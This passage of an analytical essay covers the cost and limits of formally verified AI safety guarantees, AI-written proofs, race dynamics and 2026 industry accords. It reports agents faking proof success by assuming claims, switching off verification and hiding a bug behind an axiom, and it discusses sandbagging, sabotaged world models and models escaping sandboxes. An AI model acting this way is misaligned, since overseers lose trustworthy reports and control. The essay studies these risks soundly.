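Suppose the world model has a 2% chance of being wrong, the proved risk δ is negligible, and engineers bring τ down to one in 10,000. The limit is then 2.01%, almost all of it from the model. For machines that act in the physical world, spending money on the model or the specification would therefore usually do more good than spending it on a fifth kernel. For ordinary software, where the model is close to exact, τ may be the largest term.

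Against a hostile AI, however, τ, like ε, is the chance that a flaw exists that the AI can find. Before the summer of 2026, many people would have wrongly put that chance very low for Lean. It should be much lower now for anyone who checks each proof with all of Lean's kernels, two of which are verified, but the best evidence will come from letting the strongest available models attack the whole chain, including the hardware. Each new generation of models will have to repeat the attack.

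## Whether AI will make proofs and models affordable in time

The best-documented example of how much work a large proof took before AI could write them is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with one another. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that the original proof took about 20 person-years over four years. The proof was more than 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 10,000 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill about 3,500 printed pages. It covered 7,500 lines of the C code but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine.

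Klein and colleagues estimate that verification made seL4 about five times as expensive as a kernel built with good ordinary engineering. Cutting the cost of a verified kernel to a fifth would therefore make it about as cheap as a well-made unverified one.

### How effort grows with size

In the seL4 project, effort rose in proportion to proof length, but proof length rose roughly with the square of the size of the statement to be proved. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues studied 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, and found that a lemma involving twice as many definitions typically needed about four times as many lines.

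If the same rule held for whole programs, a program of a million lines, 100 times the size of seL4, would take 10,000 times the effort to verify, or 200,000 person-years. If engineers could split it into 100 parts of seL4's size, with boundaries clean enough to verify each part separately, the total would drop to 2,000 person-years.

Neither figure is a forecast, and Klein and colleagues warn that the constants varied widely between projects. A later study found that only about 50 of 200 articles in a public archive of proofs followed the square rule, though software proofs fitted it best. In *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), a blog post about seL4, microkerneldude objects to comparing projects by their lines of proof per line of code, because that ratio is meaningful only if proof and code grow in proportion.

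### Scores on short programs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, tested how well AI can write a program together with its proof. The benchmark has 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. One task is nearly the same as the binary adder.

The model receives the specification without a plain-English description. It fills in the program and the proof, a script checks for known ways of cheating, and the verifier checks the result. If a check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It gets five attempts, or ten on the large-number arithmetic tasks, which include the adder.

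| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model | Large-number arithmetic, solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 48% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) | 5% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) | 13% |

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark gave the figures of 82%, 44% and 27%, which are the combined success rates of nine models. He also reported that success on an easier task, proving things about existing code, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% came from one model in 2024, while the 96% combined the results of a group of models in 2025. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, which is still fast progress.

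Dafny and Verus pass many small steps to automatic solvers, while in Lean the model has to write out more of the argument. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. In a sample of successful solutions that the researchers inspected, about 9% had met a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had met a badly translated one.

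Scores from early 2026 looked discouraging. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% in Dafny but only 12% in each of the other two. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean vericoding tasks with newer models, but without letting them reason at length before answering. The best, GPT-5.4, solved 25%, and the American companies' models scored at most four percentage points higher than their predecessors.

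*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that by October, several systems had solved every task in a 100-task subset of another Lean benchmark. One of them used Claude Opus 5 and cost $111 to run, although only 96 of its solutions passed under stricter rules about which axioms a proof may use. The software around a model also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same low effort setting, solved 67 tasks in one program and all 100 in another. Low scores from a model tested alone are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform with good software.

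A proof that a program gives the right answer doesn't limit how long the program takes to run, so a verified program can still be useless in practice. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems, but only six of the 52 passed the ordinary tests. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory.

OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code, are stronger evidence that AI can find hard proofs. The depth of a typical program proof is unlikely to stop a model that can answer open mathematical questions, because program proofs are usually long and shallow. But mathematicians had already stated those questions, so nobody had to decide whether a formal statement captured what people mean by "safe" or whether its axioms accurately described a factory.

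### An operating system for under $3,000

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe how they had Claude agents verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that universities use for teaching.

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 10,000 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
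| Proof | More than 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, 1.3 million of them written by agents and the rest generated by tools |
| Time | About 20 person-years over four years | 102 days |
| Who wrote the proof | People | AI agents, directed by two researchers |

Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000 in total, and the researchers also rented some computers. The largest expense was the researchers' time. If both had worked on nothing else for all 102 days, the project would have taken 204 person-days, or a little under one working year, compared with 20 working years for seL4.

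The two projects proved different things, so the comparison is rough. The seL4 team had to invent many of its methods. It also later proved that one program cannot read another's secrets, which the xv6 proof does not cover. The xv6 proof also doesn't show that the system will ever respond, only that any response is permitted. But it does cover the start-up code, several processors working at once and sudden power cuts, and it applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

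The agents also kept the proof up to date. De Millo and colleagues had argued in 1979 that old proofs would be of little help once a program changed. The researchers updated xv6 to a new version 26 times, and each time the addresses in the compiled program shifted and broke proofs. A typical repair took an agent 35 minutes and required two instructions from the researchers. The longest took 12 hours, and in that case both the specification and the code had changed.

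*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar experience at a German security company, where AI agents wrote and verified nearly all of 77,700 lines of security software. Three of the modules together needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees. Supervising the agents on one of these took about six hours, whereas a junior developer had earlier spent about six weeks on comparable work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but stresses that this rests on a single comparison. For most modules, the proofs show only that the program cannot fail in certain ways, such as reading past the end of a list, not that it computes the right result.

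In a third case, one person directing AI agents on evenings and weekends took a verified chip design as far as submission for manufacture within weeks. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* concludes that AI has changed how much effort it takes to produce proofs but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust them.

### What cheap proofs leave to pay for

Dickson expected proofs to become easier to find. But the fourth limitation in his critique is that the main obstacles to safety guarantees for AI are writing the specification and building the model, which come before the proof. He saw little evidence that AI would transform either task soon. He therefore predicted that AI would greatly help against the gravest threats only once it was superintelligent, if ever, and that this would be too late.

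Suppose that proof takes up 70 of every 100 hours in a project, and that specification, modelling and everything else take up 30.

| Proof becomes | Everything else becomes | Hours left, out of 100 | The project becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times cheaper | No cheaper | 0.7 + 30 = 30.7 | 3.3 times cheaper |
| 100 times cheaper | 2 times cheaper | 0.7 + 15 = 15.7 | 6.4 times cheaper |
| Free | 2 times cheaper | 0 + 15 = 15 | 6.7 times cheaper |
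| 100 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 | 27 times cheaper |

Once proof is 100 times cheaper, nearly all further savings have to come from work other than proof, because even free proof would save almost nothing more.

The prospects for verified software are better than Dickson's argument may suggest, because a fivefold saving would bring a kernel like seL4 down to the cost of ordinary engineering, and the estimated saving is 6.4-fold. The saving would be much smaller for a safety case for a DNA synthesiser or a power grid, where most of the work is modelling. If proof took only 5 of the 100 hours, making it 100 times faster and everything else twice as fast would leave 47.6 hours, a saving of about half.

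The xv6 project supports Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies. Specifications of individual functions made up about 7% of the lines the agents wrote, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing specifications took longer than anything else. They also found that the agents were poor at inventing abstractions. The agents specified the file system in terms of individual bytes on the disk, and these specifications became so long and fragile that the work stalled. After the researchers made the agents define what a file and a directory are, the agents could finish the proofs.

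Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal. The researchers blamed themselves for not fully understanding the problem they had set. They threw the work away and started again with a more precise request. They needed three rounds for three parts of the system. In all, they typed about 160,000 words of instructions, roughly three times the length of their paper.

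### Evidence that AI speeds up the other work

Making proofs easier to produce also makes specifications easier to write. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification, they had an agent try to prove it anyway. This took them little effort, and the attempt usually failed at the cases they had overlooked. Agents also reviewed one another's plans. After one agent had spent two days trying to redesign part of the proof without success, two others found its mistakes in a few hours, over about ten exchanges. It then finished the job in two hours.

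*SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes specifications for C programs, at an average of 28 minutes and 62 cents each. It compares this with a project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying one piece of security software. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage because the five months included the full verification of a real product. A specification derived from existing code can also record what the program does instead of what its users need.

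Philipp's agents show what can go wrong when AI writes the specification. In the login protocol SSH, each session key depends on several values joined in a fixed order. An agent swapped two of them, but every proof still passed because the specification did not include the order. The mistake became apparent only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, and the first message failed.

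AI can help with models in the same way if there is something to compare them with. The xv6 proof relies on a model of the computer, built around an official description of the processor, to which the researchers added memory, a disk and other devices. They then used programs written by the agents to run 77 tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. Comparing the results with the model revealed 35 discrepancies. In the model, for instance, the disk always handled requests in the order they arrived, but the emulator sometimes changed the order. Work on the proof had already exposed an error in the official processor description, which its maintainers accepted.

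This is good evidence against the view that AI helps only with proofs. It also shows how many mistakes two experts can make when modelling a computer, which Barwise considered far easier to model than its users. They could correct those mistakes quickly because each test took very little time and did no harm, whereas nobody can test a model of a pathogen on people.

Dickson gives a further reason for doubt. Experts have already spent millions of hours modelling physics, cells and brains, and human-level AI would only add more experts. This is weak as an argument about labour, because if people have spent five million hours on a problem, a million AI workers of equal ability could match that in five hours. But scientists also need measurements, and adding experts doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. AI should therefore speed up modelling most where the data already exist or engineers can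 collect them quickly, as with computers and much factory equipment. It should help least with living things, the area where Dickson sees the worst threats.

ARIA dropped plans to fund specialised AI for this work because it expects ordinary models to gain the necessary abilities anyway, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For models of the physical world, though, there is still no result comparable to xv6.

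### The race with more capable AI

In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple recalled that when he first wrote down his plan in 2022, he expected it to take 5 to 10 years. Many people thought that estimate was absurdly short. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, said the plan would take 30 to 60 years and called it hopeless.

Dalrymple's forecast range is 2027 to 2032, which he now describes as "kind of too late". He says the method would have had to be ready already to stop anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence, though he doesn't think the research has fallen behind. If the modelling tools arrived at the end of 2027, as he expects, and scientists then took three years to build and audit a first serious model of a power grid, the model would be ready around the end of 2030. That would be within his forecast range but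 too late for the plan's original purpose.

So far, Dalrymple's optimism about verification looks justified. A complete Unix-like kernel was verified in 102 days, which would have seemed unrealistic in 2022. But Leahy's figure was for the whole plan, including the world models, and work on those has barely begun.

AI may get better at proofs and become more dangerous at a similar pace, because much of what makes a model good at proofs, such as the ability to work on a technical problem for days and notice what everyone else has missed, also makes it good at breaking into computers. In 2026, Claude agents verified xv6, and Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, so cheap proofs have not arrived safely ahead of dangerous AI. Defenders who need only proofs about software may be able to keep up, because they can use each new model as soon as it appears. But faster AI progress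 leaves less time for defenses that also require years of measurement and auditing.

### Using untrusted AI to make AI safe

Critics also consider the plan circular. If only a very powerful AI can produce the models and proofs, people need a powerful AI before they have any way to make one safe. Dickson says that a strategy that strictly requires human-level AI should not inspire much confidence.

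Tegmark's reply is that nobody has to trust the AI, because a short checker will reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it.

This reply works for proofs about programs, and xv6 is a large-scale example. To know what its main theorem means, a person needs to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines in the official processor model. At 100 lines an hour, that would take about six and a half working weeks. Reading all 1.6 million lines at the same pace would take eight years, but the proof assistant, Rocq, makes that unnecessary. The checker still has to be sound. The flaws found in Lean in 2026 show that making a checker sound takes work, but it doesn't require a trustworthy AI.

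Someone still has to check that the AI has answered the question it was asked. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove certain claims, it used a command that made the tool assume them, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began switching off verification for parts of the code. An agent working on xv6 also added an axiom that hid a bug. People can catch such tricks with fairly simple checks, since Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

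A mistaken assumption in the theorem itself is harder to catch. Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich believed they had proved that files on xv6 survive a power cut. The proof was valid, but the theorem assumed that the machine started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every cut, so it established nothing about saved files. The agents had noted the problem in a long project document that the researchers had not read in full. The researchers learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

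Those agents were not trying to deceive anyone. A hostile AI that helped to write a world model could leave out a weakness that it meant to exploit later, and every proof based on that model would still pass the checker. Tegmark's reply does not cover this, because a proof checker can't test whether a model matches the world. People would have to find the omission by experiment, by reading the model or by asking other AI systems, which might miss it too. An AI could also deliberately do its work badly. A checker rejects invalid proofs, but it can't detect that the AI could have found a valid one and chose not to.

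How serious this circularity is therefore depends on which AI can do the modelling. If systems that people can already control are good enough, people can use them to build and test the models before they need those models to contain a stronger system. This has already happened for small pieces of software. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into verified code. If he is right, the most capable systems would also be the easiest to replace with programs people can check. For biology and human behaviour, nobody knows whether an AI good enough to build the model would still be weak enough to control without it.

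## What guarantees cost in competition and what coordination they need

A company that waits for a proof before it releases an AI system can lose customers to a company that doesn't wait. Making proofs easier to produce would reduce this problem but not end it, because a guarantee can also make a system less capable, delay its release, or prevent it from doing some tasks.

### Three ways to lose ground

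Weaker performance is the easiest drawback of guarantees to measure. The image classifiers, for example, lost accuracy when researchers trained them in a way that made proofs easier. Better knowledge can restore some of the lost performance, as the thermometer did for the self-driving car.

The length of the delay depends on what the guarantee covers. AI agents typically repaired the xv6 proofs in about half an hour, which no customer would notice, but building and auditing a model of a power grid could take years. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that American companies lead Chinese ones by months, and that the gap will shrink to weeks or days within a few years. He also said that business customers choose the best model available, so even a small lead wins a huge share of the market. A company with a three-month lead that spent four months on a proof would fall a month behind and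 might lose most of those customers.

Safety measures other than proof can also cause such delays. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage for ordinary safety and security work.

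The largest disadvantage of requiring guarantees may be that some tasks can't be done under one. Dalrymple guessed, without giving a method, that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks with a unique, specifiable answer. He was answering a question about what people could safely get from a contained superintelligence if the world had agreed to pause, and he assumed they would have enough time to write the specifications.

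If this guess is right, an unrestricted competitor can sell into a market 8 to 20 times as large as the one open to a developer who accepts the restriction, so few companies would accept it voluntarily. If the true share were 40%, the competitor's market would be only two and a half times as large, and customers who valued safety might make up much of the difference.

The guess may be too low because it leaves out looser designs, such as a backup controller that only has to be able to stop a machine in time. But clients often discover what they want only after they see a draft, so the guess may instead be too high. A share of GDP is also a poor measure of what matters most in an emergency. Protective masks make up a tiny part of the economy, but a factory that provably makes only masks could be very valuable in a pandemic.

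In some markets, a guarantee may be an advantage. ARIA argues that society loses useful applications of AI when organisations cannot trust it enough to adopt it. A grid operator who refuses to connect an unverified controller will buy only from a company that can supply a verified one. Competition then pushes developers towards proof, but only where buyers know they would bear the damage from a failure.

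### A tool with a loop around it

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports having AI write verified software, as Tegmark proposes, but gives two reasons why it cannot replace work on the safety of general AI.

One is that it would be uncompetitive. He doesn't think explicit software, whose steps a programmer can read, will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He is happy for people to use explicit software where it does work better, but trained networks are better for the remaining tasks, and somebody still has to deal with the risks there.

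His other reason is that a tool doesn't stay a tool. Suppose a company releases an AI that only answers questions. A user can then do the following:

1. Ask the AI which action would be best for a robot to take next, written as commands the robot accepts.
2. Have a short program pass those commands to the robot.
3. Have the program report what happened and ask the question again.

The result is an agent that pursues a goal in the physical world. The AI hasn't changed, and the user has added only what Hatfield-Dodds calls "a trivial for-loop", a few lines of code that repeat an instruction.

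Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a network behind a gatekeeper could do as well as an AI with its own goals on any problem people want solved. This is hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's estimate of 5 to 12% of GDP. Omohundro's method would cover more than that, because he doesn't insist on a single right answer, but it is hard to see how it would cover a negotiation or a conversation with a patient. Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument on this point.

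Omohundro has a stronger answer to the loop. He says his proposal addresses exactly how easy it is to turn a tool into an agent. If the robot itself rejects every command that lacks a valid proof, it doesn't matter whether the command came from a person, a tool or a tool in a loop. But every manufacturer of robots, drones and DNA synthesisers would then have to build this gate into its machines, and every owner would have to leave it in place. That would take the cooperation of many more people than the handful who run the leading AI companies.

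He also worries about small models. He wrote in early 2025 that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI always needed trillion-dollar data centres, because governments could regulate those. But he saw signs that an AI running on a phone might be able to cause harm, citing R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Microsoft research on small models that are good at mathematics. No developer's gatekeeper covers a model like that. Its owner can put it in any loop without anyone else knowing that it is running.

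Protected machines would still limit what a small model could do, and so would verified software, which lacks many of the flaws attackers look for. A waterworks can install such software and benefit from it whatever everyone else does. But a company that puts its best model behind a gatekeeper bears the whole burden while the rest of the world shares the benefit. Guarantees that protect a defender can therefore spread without an agreement, but those that restrain a developer probably need one.

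### When restraint is stable

A simple game shows what such an agreement has to overcome. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either show restraint, by releasing only systems with a guarantee, or race. The table uses invented numbers for the profit each would make if nothing went wrong.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | A earns 30, B earns 30 | A earns 10, B earns 50 |
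| A races | A earns 50, B earns 10 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

If both developers hold back, each earns 30 instead of 40, because guaranteed systems can do fewer tasks. A developer that races alone also takes customers from the other. On these figures both will race, because racing earns a developer 50 instead of 30 if its rival holds back, and 40 instead of 10 if its rival races.

Now suppose each developer that races raises the probability of a catastrophe by q, and a catastrophe would lower each developer's payoff by 100, whether or not that developer had raced. Each developer's expected payoff then falls by 100q if one races and by 200q if both do. The next table shows one developer's expected payoffs.

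| Each racer adds (q) | Both restrained | It races alone | It is restrained alone | Both race | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 48 | 8 | 36 | Both race, and both prefer this to mutual restraint |
| 10% | 30 | 40 | 0 | 20 | Both race, though both would be better off restrained |
| 25% | 30 | 25 | −15 | −10 | Each holds back if it trusts the other to do so, and otherwise races |
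| 40% | 30 | 10 | −30 | −40 | Both hold back |

Restraint is stable when neither developer gains by being the first to abandon it:

30 ≥ 50 − 100q

This is true once q reaches 20%. But up to 30%, racing is also stable, because a developer whose rival is already racing does better by racing too.

Each row needs a different remedy. At 25%, the developers have no reason to cheat but need good evidence about each other. At 10%, a developer gains 10 by breaking the agreement, so the agreement also needs a penalty of more than 10 if inspectors catch every violation, or more than 20 if they catch half. At 2%, neither developer wants an agreement.

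Whether developers race depends on how large they believe the risk to be. Suppose A thinks q is 2% and B thinks it is 25%. A will race whatever B does. B knows this and will race too, because it expects to lose 10 by racing and 15 by holding back. One optimistic developer can therefore be enough to start a race that all the others consider reckless.

The thresholds also depend on whose losses a developer counts. If a developer cared about people outside the company and so put the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for stable restraint would fall from 20% to 2%. This is a reason for governments to set the rules, since they are supposed to count everyone's losses. Technical progress can also lower the threshold. If better guaranteed systems raised the profit from mutual restraint from 30 to 40, the threshold would fall from 20% to 10%.

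### Why Dalrymple gave up on a general slowdown

In his original plan, Dalrymple assumed that researchers would find a way to use powerful AI safely, and that international coordination would then make everyone with enough computing power use that method or an equivalent. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he worked on this assumption from 2022 until 2025. He still thinks the method is technically possible, but no longer expects governments and companies to agree to it.

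One reason is China's effort to make its own advanced chips. Dalrymple cites a late-2025 Reuters report on what he calls a Manhattan Project to overcome China's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the most advanced chip factories need. He thinks the project rules out a general slowdown whether or not it works, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will. Presumably they would see less need to accept limits on AI if they expected to have all the chips they wanted.

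His other reason is that people have seen the risk as lower since about 2024. He thinks current alignment methods are working well enough that each side now has less to fear from its own AI than from a rival who secretly breaks the agreement. His estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster fell from above 70% in 2022 to less than 5%. He says some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down, as in the top row of the table.

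He conceded that a big warning shot could reverse this if it was "genuinely different from misuse", but thought one unlikely. He said an agreement not to build such systems would be very easy to reach if everyone believed that the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more.

Events have since partly overtaken this view. In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described a leading developer asking for the restraint that Dalrymple had thought few would want. The same week, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with competing companies. This followed resignations and disclosures about AI agents that had worked together to break out of their test environments. Those incidents come close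 to the kind of warning Dalrymple described, because they were not cases of people misusing AI.

Altman's interest shows that beliefs about risk can change within months, but not that a pause is achievable. Siddiqui notes that a consensus among competitors may be difficult. Dalrymple's argument about China concerns governments, so none of this affects it, and he may well still be right.

Dalrymple does think that the United States and China could agree to limit misuse. Each would stop publishing the weights of its most capable models, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without supervision. The public could still use the models through a service whose classifiers block requests for help with catastrophic acts, or governments could restrict access to vetted organisations. Both countries could keep competing in military and economic uses, so neither would give up what it most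 wants. This agreement would also address part of Omohundro's worry about small open models, although nobody can recall the ones that people have already downloaded.

### Proofs that rivals can check

In her essay defending guaranteed safe AI against its critics, Ammann argues the opposite, that proofs could make coordination easier. Countries and companies often fail to agree because neither side can tell whether the other is keeping its word. A proof would let them check without trusting each other. For example, it could show that a DNA sequence carries no warning flag, or that a computer cluster used no more than an agreed number of operations to train a model. She argues that test results make this harder because outsiders usually need a lot of commercially or strategically sensitive information before they can rely on them.

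She adds that developers could use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a developer might tell a colour-blind inspector that one of two balls is red and the other green. The balls look the same to her, so she tests him by holding them behind her back, swapping them or leaving them as they are, and showing them again. He then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

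Cryptographers can do the same for any statement with an ordinary proof that a computer can check quickly. Suppose two governments agree to limit the number of operations used in training. Each chip could keep a signed count of the operations it performs, and a developer could prove that the counts add up to less than the limit. The other government would not learn the individual counts or anything about the model.

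The proof covers only the chips that the developer declares. Dalrymple points out that a country could hide a data centre under a mountain, and that it could not be detected through the air and the ground as a nuclear test can. The developer's proof would still be valid, but its premise that all the chips had been declared would be false. To establish that premise, inspectors need shipping records, satellite pictures and access to buildings.

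Rivals can already check some useful things, mostly about software.

| What a rival wants to know | Can it check today? | What it still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A published program meets a published specification | Yes, by running a proof checker | The specification, the checker and its own computer |
| A distant machine is running that program | Partly, by remote attestation | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has stolen the chip's key |
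| A secret program meets a published specification | In principle, by a zero-knowledge proof, but not routinely for large systems | The specification, and that this is the program in use |
| Declared chips stayed below a training limit | Not as a routine service | The counters, and that the developer declared every chip |
| A general AI will not cause a catastrophe | No | Nobody has an adequate specification or world model to prove it against |

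In its May 2026 programme thesis, ARIA lists the transfer of proofs between organisations among its open problems. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system the company actually runs, and the company sometimes needs to keep secrets. According to the thesis, existing work on zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware is relevant, but adapting it to problems of this size "requires further work".

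Ammann's argument works when the parties want an agreement and lack one only because they can't trust one another, as with the two developers when q is 25%. At 10%, proofs could help inspectors catch violations, but somebody would still have to impose the penalty. At 2%, proofs would make no difference. Ammann and Dalrymple may both be right, because Ammann is describing parties that want an agreement, while Dalrymple is describing governments that don't want a slowdown.

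Dalrymple has since found another use for proofs between parties that don't trust each other. He expects both rogue AI and a large amount of well-aligned AI, and hopes the aligned systems will form a defensive coalition. To work together, they would have to prove to each other that the software and designs they exchange do what they are supposed to. The proofs would cover those products, not any system's intentions, so the plan relies on other methods to produce the aligned AI.

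### What companies and governments ask for in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are also meant to keep models from breaking into outside systems.
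- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements, though it leaves room for laws later. Trump called it morally binding. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu also writes that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If internal controls can fail in this way, the outside auditor is the most important of the four layers.

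Stan (2026) explains in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene its board committee. The companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

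OpenAI wants its competitors to go further. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but argue for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI's reasoning matches the payoff table. A developer that holds back alone can fall behind, but if several apply the same rules, each has a clearer idea of what the others must do.

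OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to tell when a model has reached a limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

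Neither the accord nor OpenAI's proposal requires a quantitative guarantee of safety in the sense of the 2024 paper. Under the accord, each company writes its own minimum standards, and its auditor judges whether the controls work. OpenAI's proposal does include a number, perplexity, but it measures a model's ability, not the probability that the model will do harm. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that OpenAI has not settled where the threshold would lie or how a company would pass the check.

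The global standard that Tegmark and Omohundro called for in 2023, which would let powerful hardware run only with a valid proof, is much further off than either of these. ARIA began its programme hoping to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, but it now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely.

Proofs could still strengthen the companies' promises. The part of the accord about models that break into other systems depends heavily on the software that confines them, and an auditor could ask for a proof that this software meets a published specification. In principle, a developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its model complies with a limit based on perplexity. It would publish a fingerprint of the model and prove the model's score on an agreed text without revealing the model. Competitors would still have to find out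 by other means whether the developer had a stronger, undeclared model.

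## What would show that the bet is paying off or failing

Companies and governments have little reason to demand proofs for machines that act in the physical world until somebody builds a working example. In the summer of 2024, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the 2024 paper, published a list of 14 projects that could advance or demonstrate the idea. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that it would fail.

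### A bet on a lock

A lock suits the purpose because it is about the simplest physical device that has to withstand an intelligent attacker. Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he was saying the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. At those odds, Goldhaber's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks it has more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of winning.

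They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching copies exist.
- If the locks exist by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anybody succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.
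- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half the stake to charity.

The design must also allow at least 1,000 different keys, and the pickers may study it in advance, as they can with ordinary locks.

Goldhaber at first questioned the need for three copies, since even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a lock somebody can make only once is not practical. Spare copies would also help the pickers, who might bend a part a few hours into a challenge and stop even the right key from working. Goldhaber accepted this.

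The meaning of "pick" was harder to settle. One commenter wanted to know in advance whether a custom-built device would count if it worked in a way no locksmith had thought of, and assumed it would unless it was a robot arm that took the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another objected that defining "pick" is a large part of the verification problem, so the two sides should not do that work before the bet began. An arbiter could decide later whether the definition in the proof was adequate. Omohundro said that any security claim is relative to a class of attackers. He favoured designs that physically separate the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, because pickers exploit the fact that today's locks do both at once.

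A lock made without any proof shows why the definition matters. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes an "unpickable" lock whose inventor sent copies to several lock pickers. One of them opened it by impressioning. He put a blank key in the lock, turned it gently, filed the metal where the pins had left marks, and repeated this for over an hour. A proof that nobody could push the pins into place with a tool might have been valid for this lock, but he would still have got in.

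Goldhaber later reported that his estimate of his chances had fallen below 10%, roughly the point where the bet stops being worth taking. He had expected at least one project combining physical devices with verified software to start within six months, but none did. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. As of early December 2026, no verified lock design is publicly known, so Hatfield-Dodds looks almost certain to win on 31 December.

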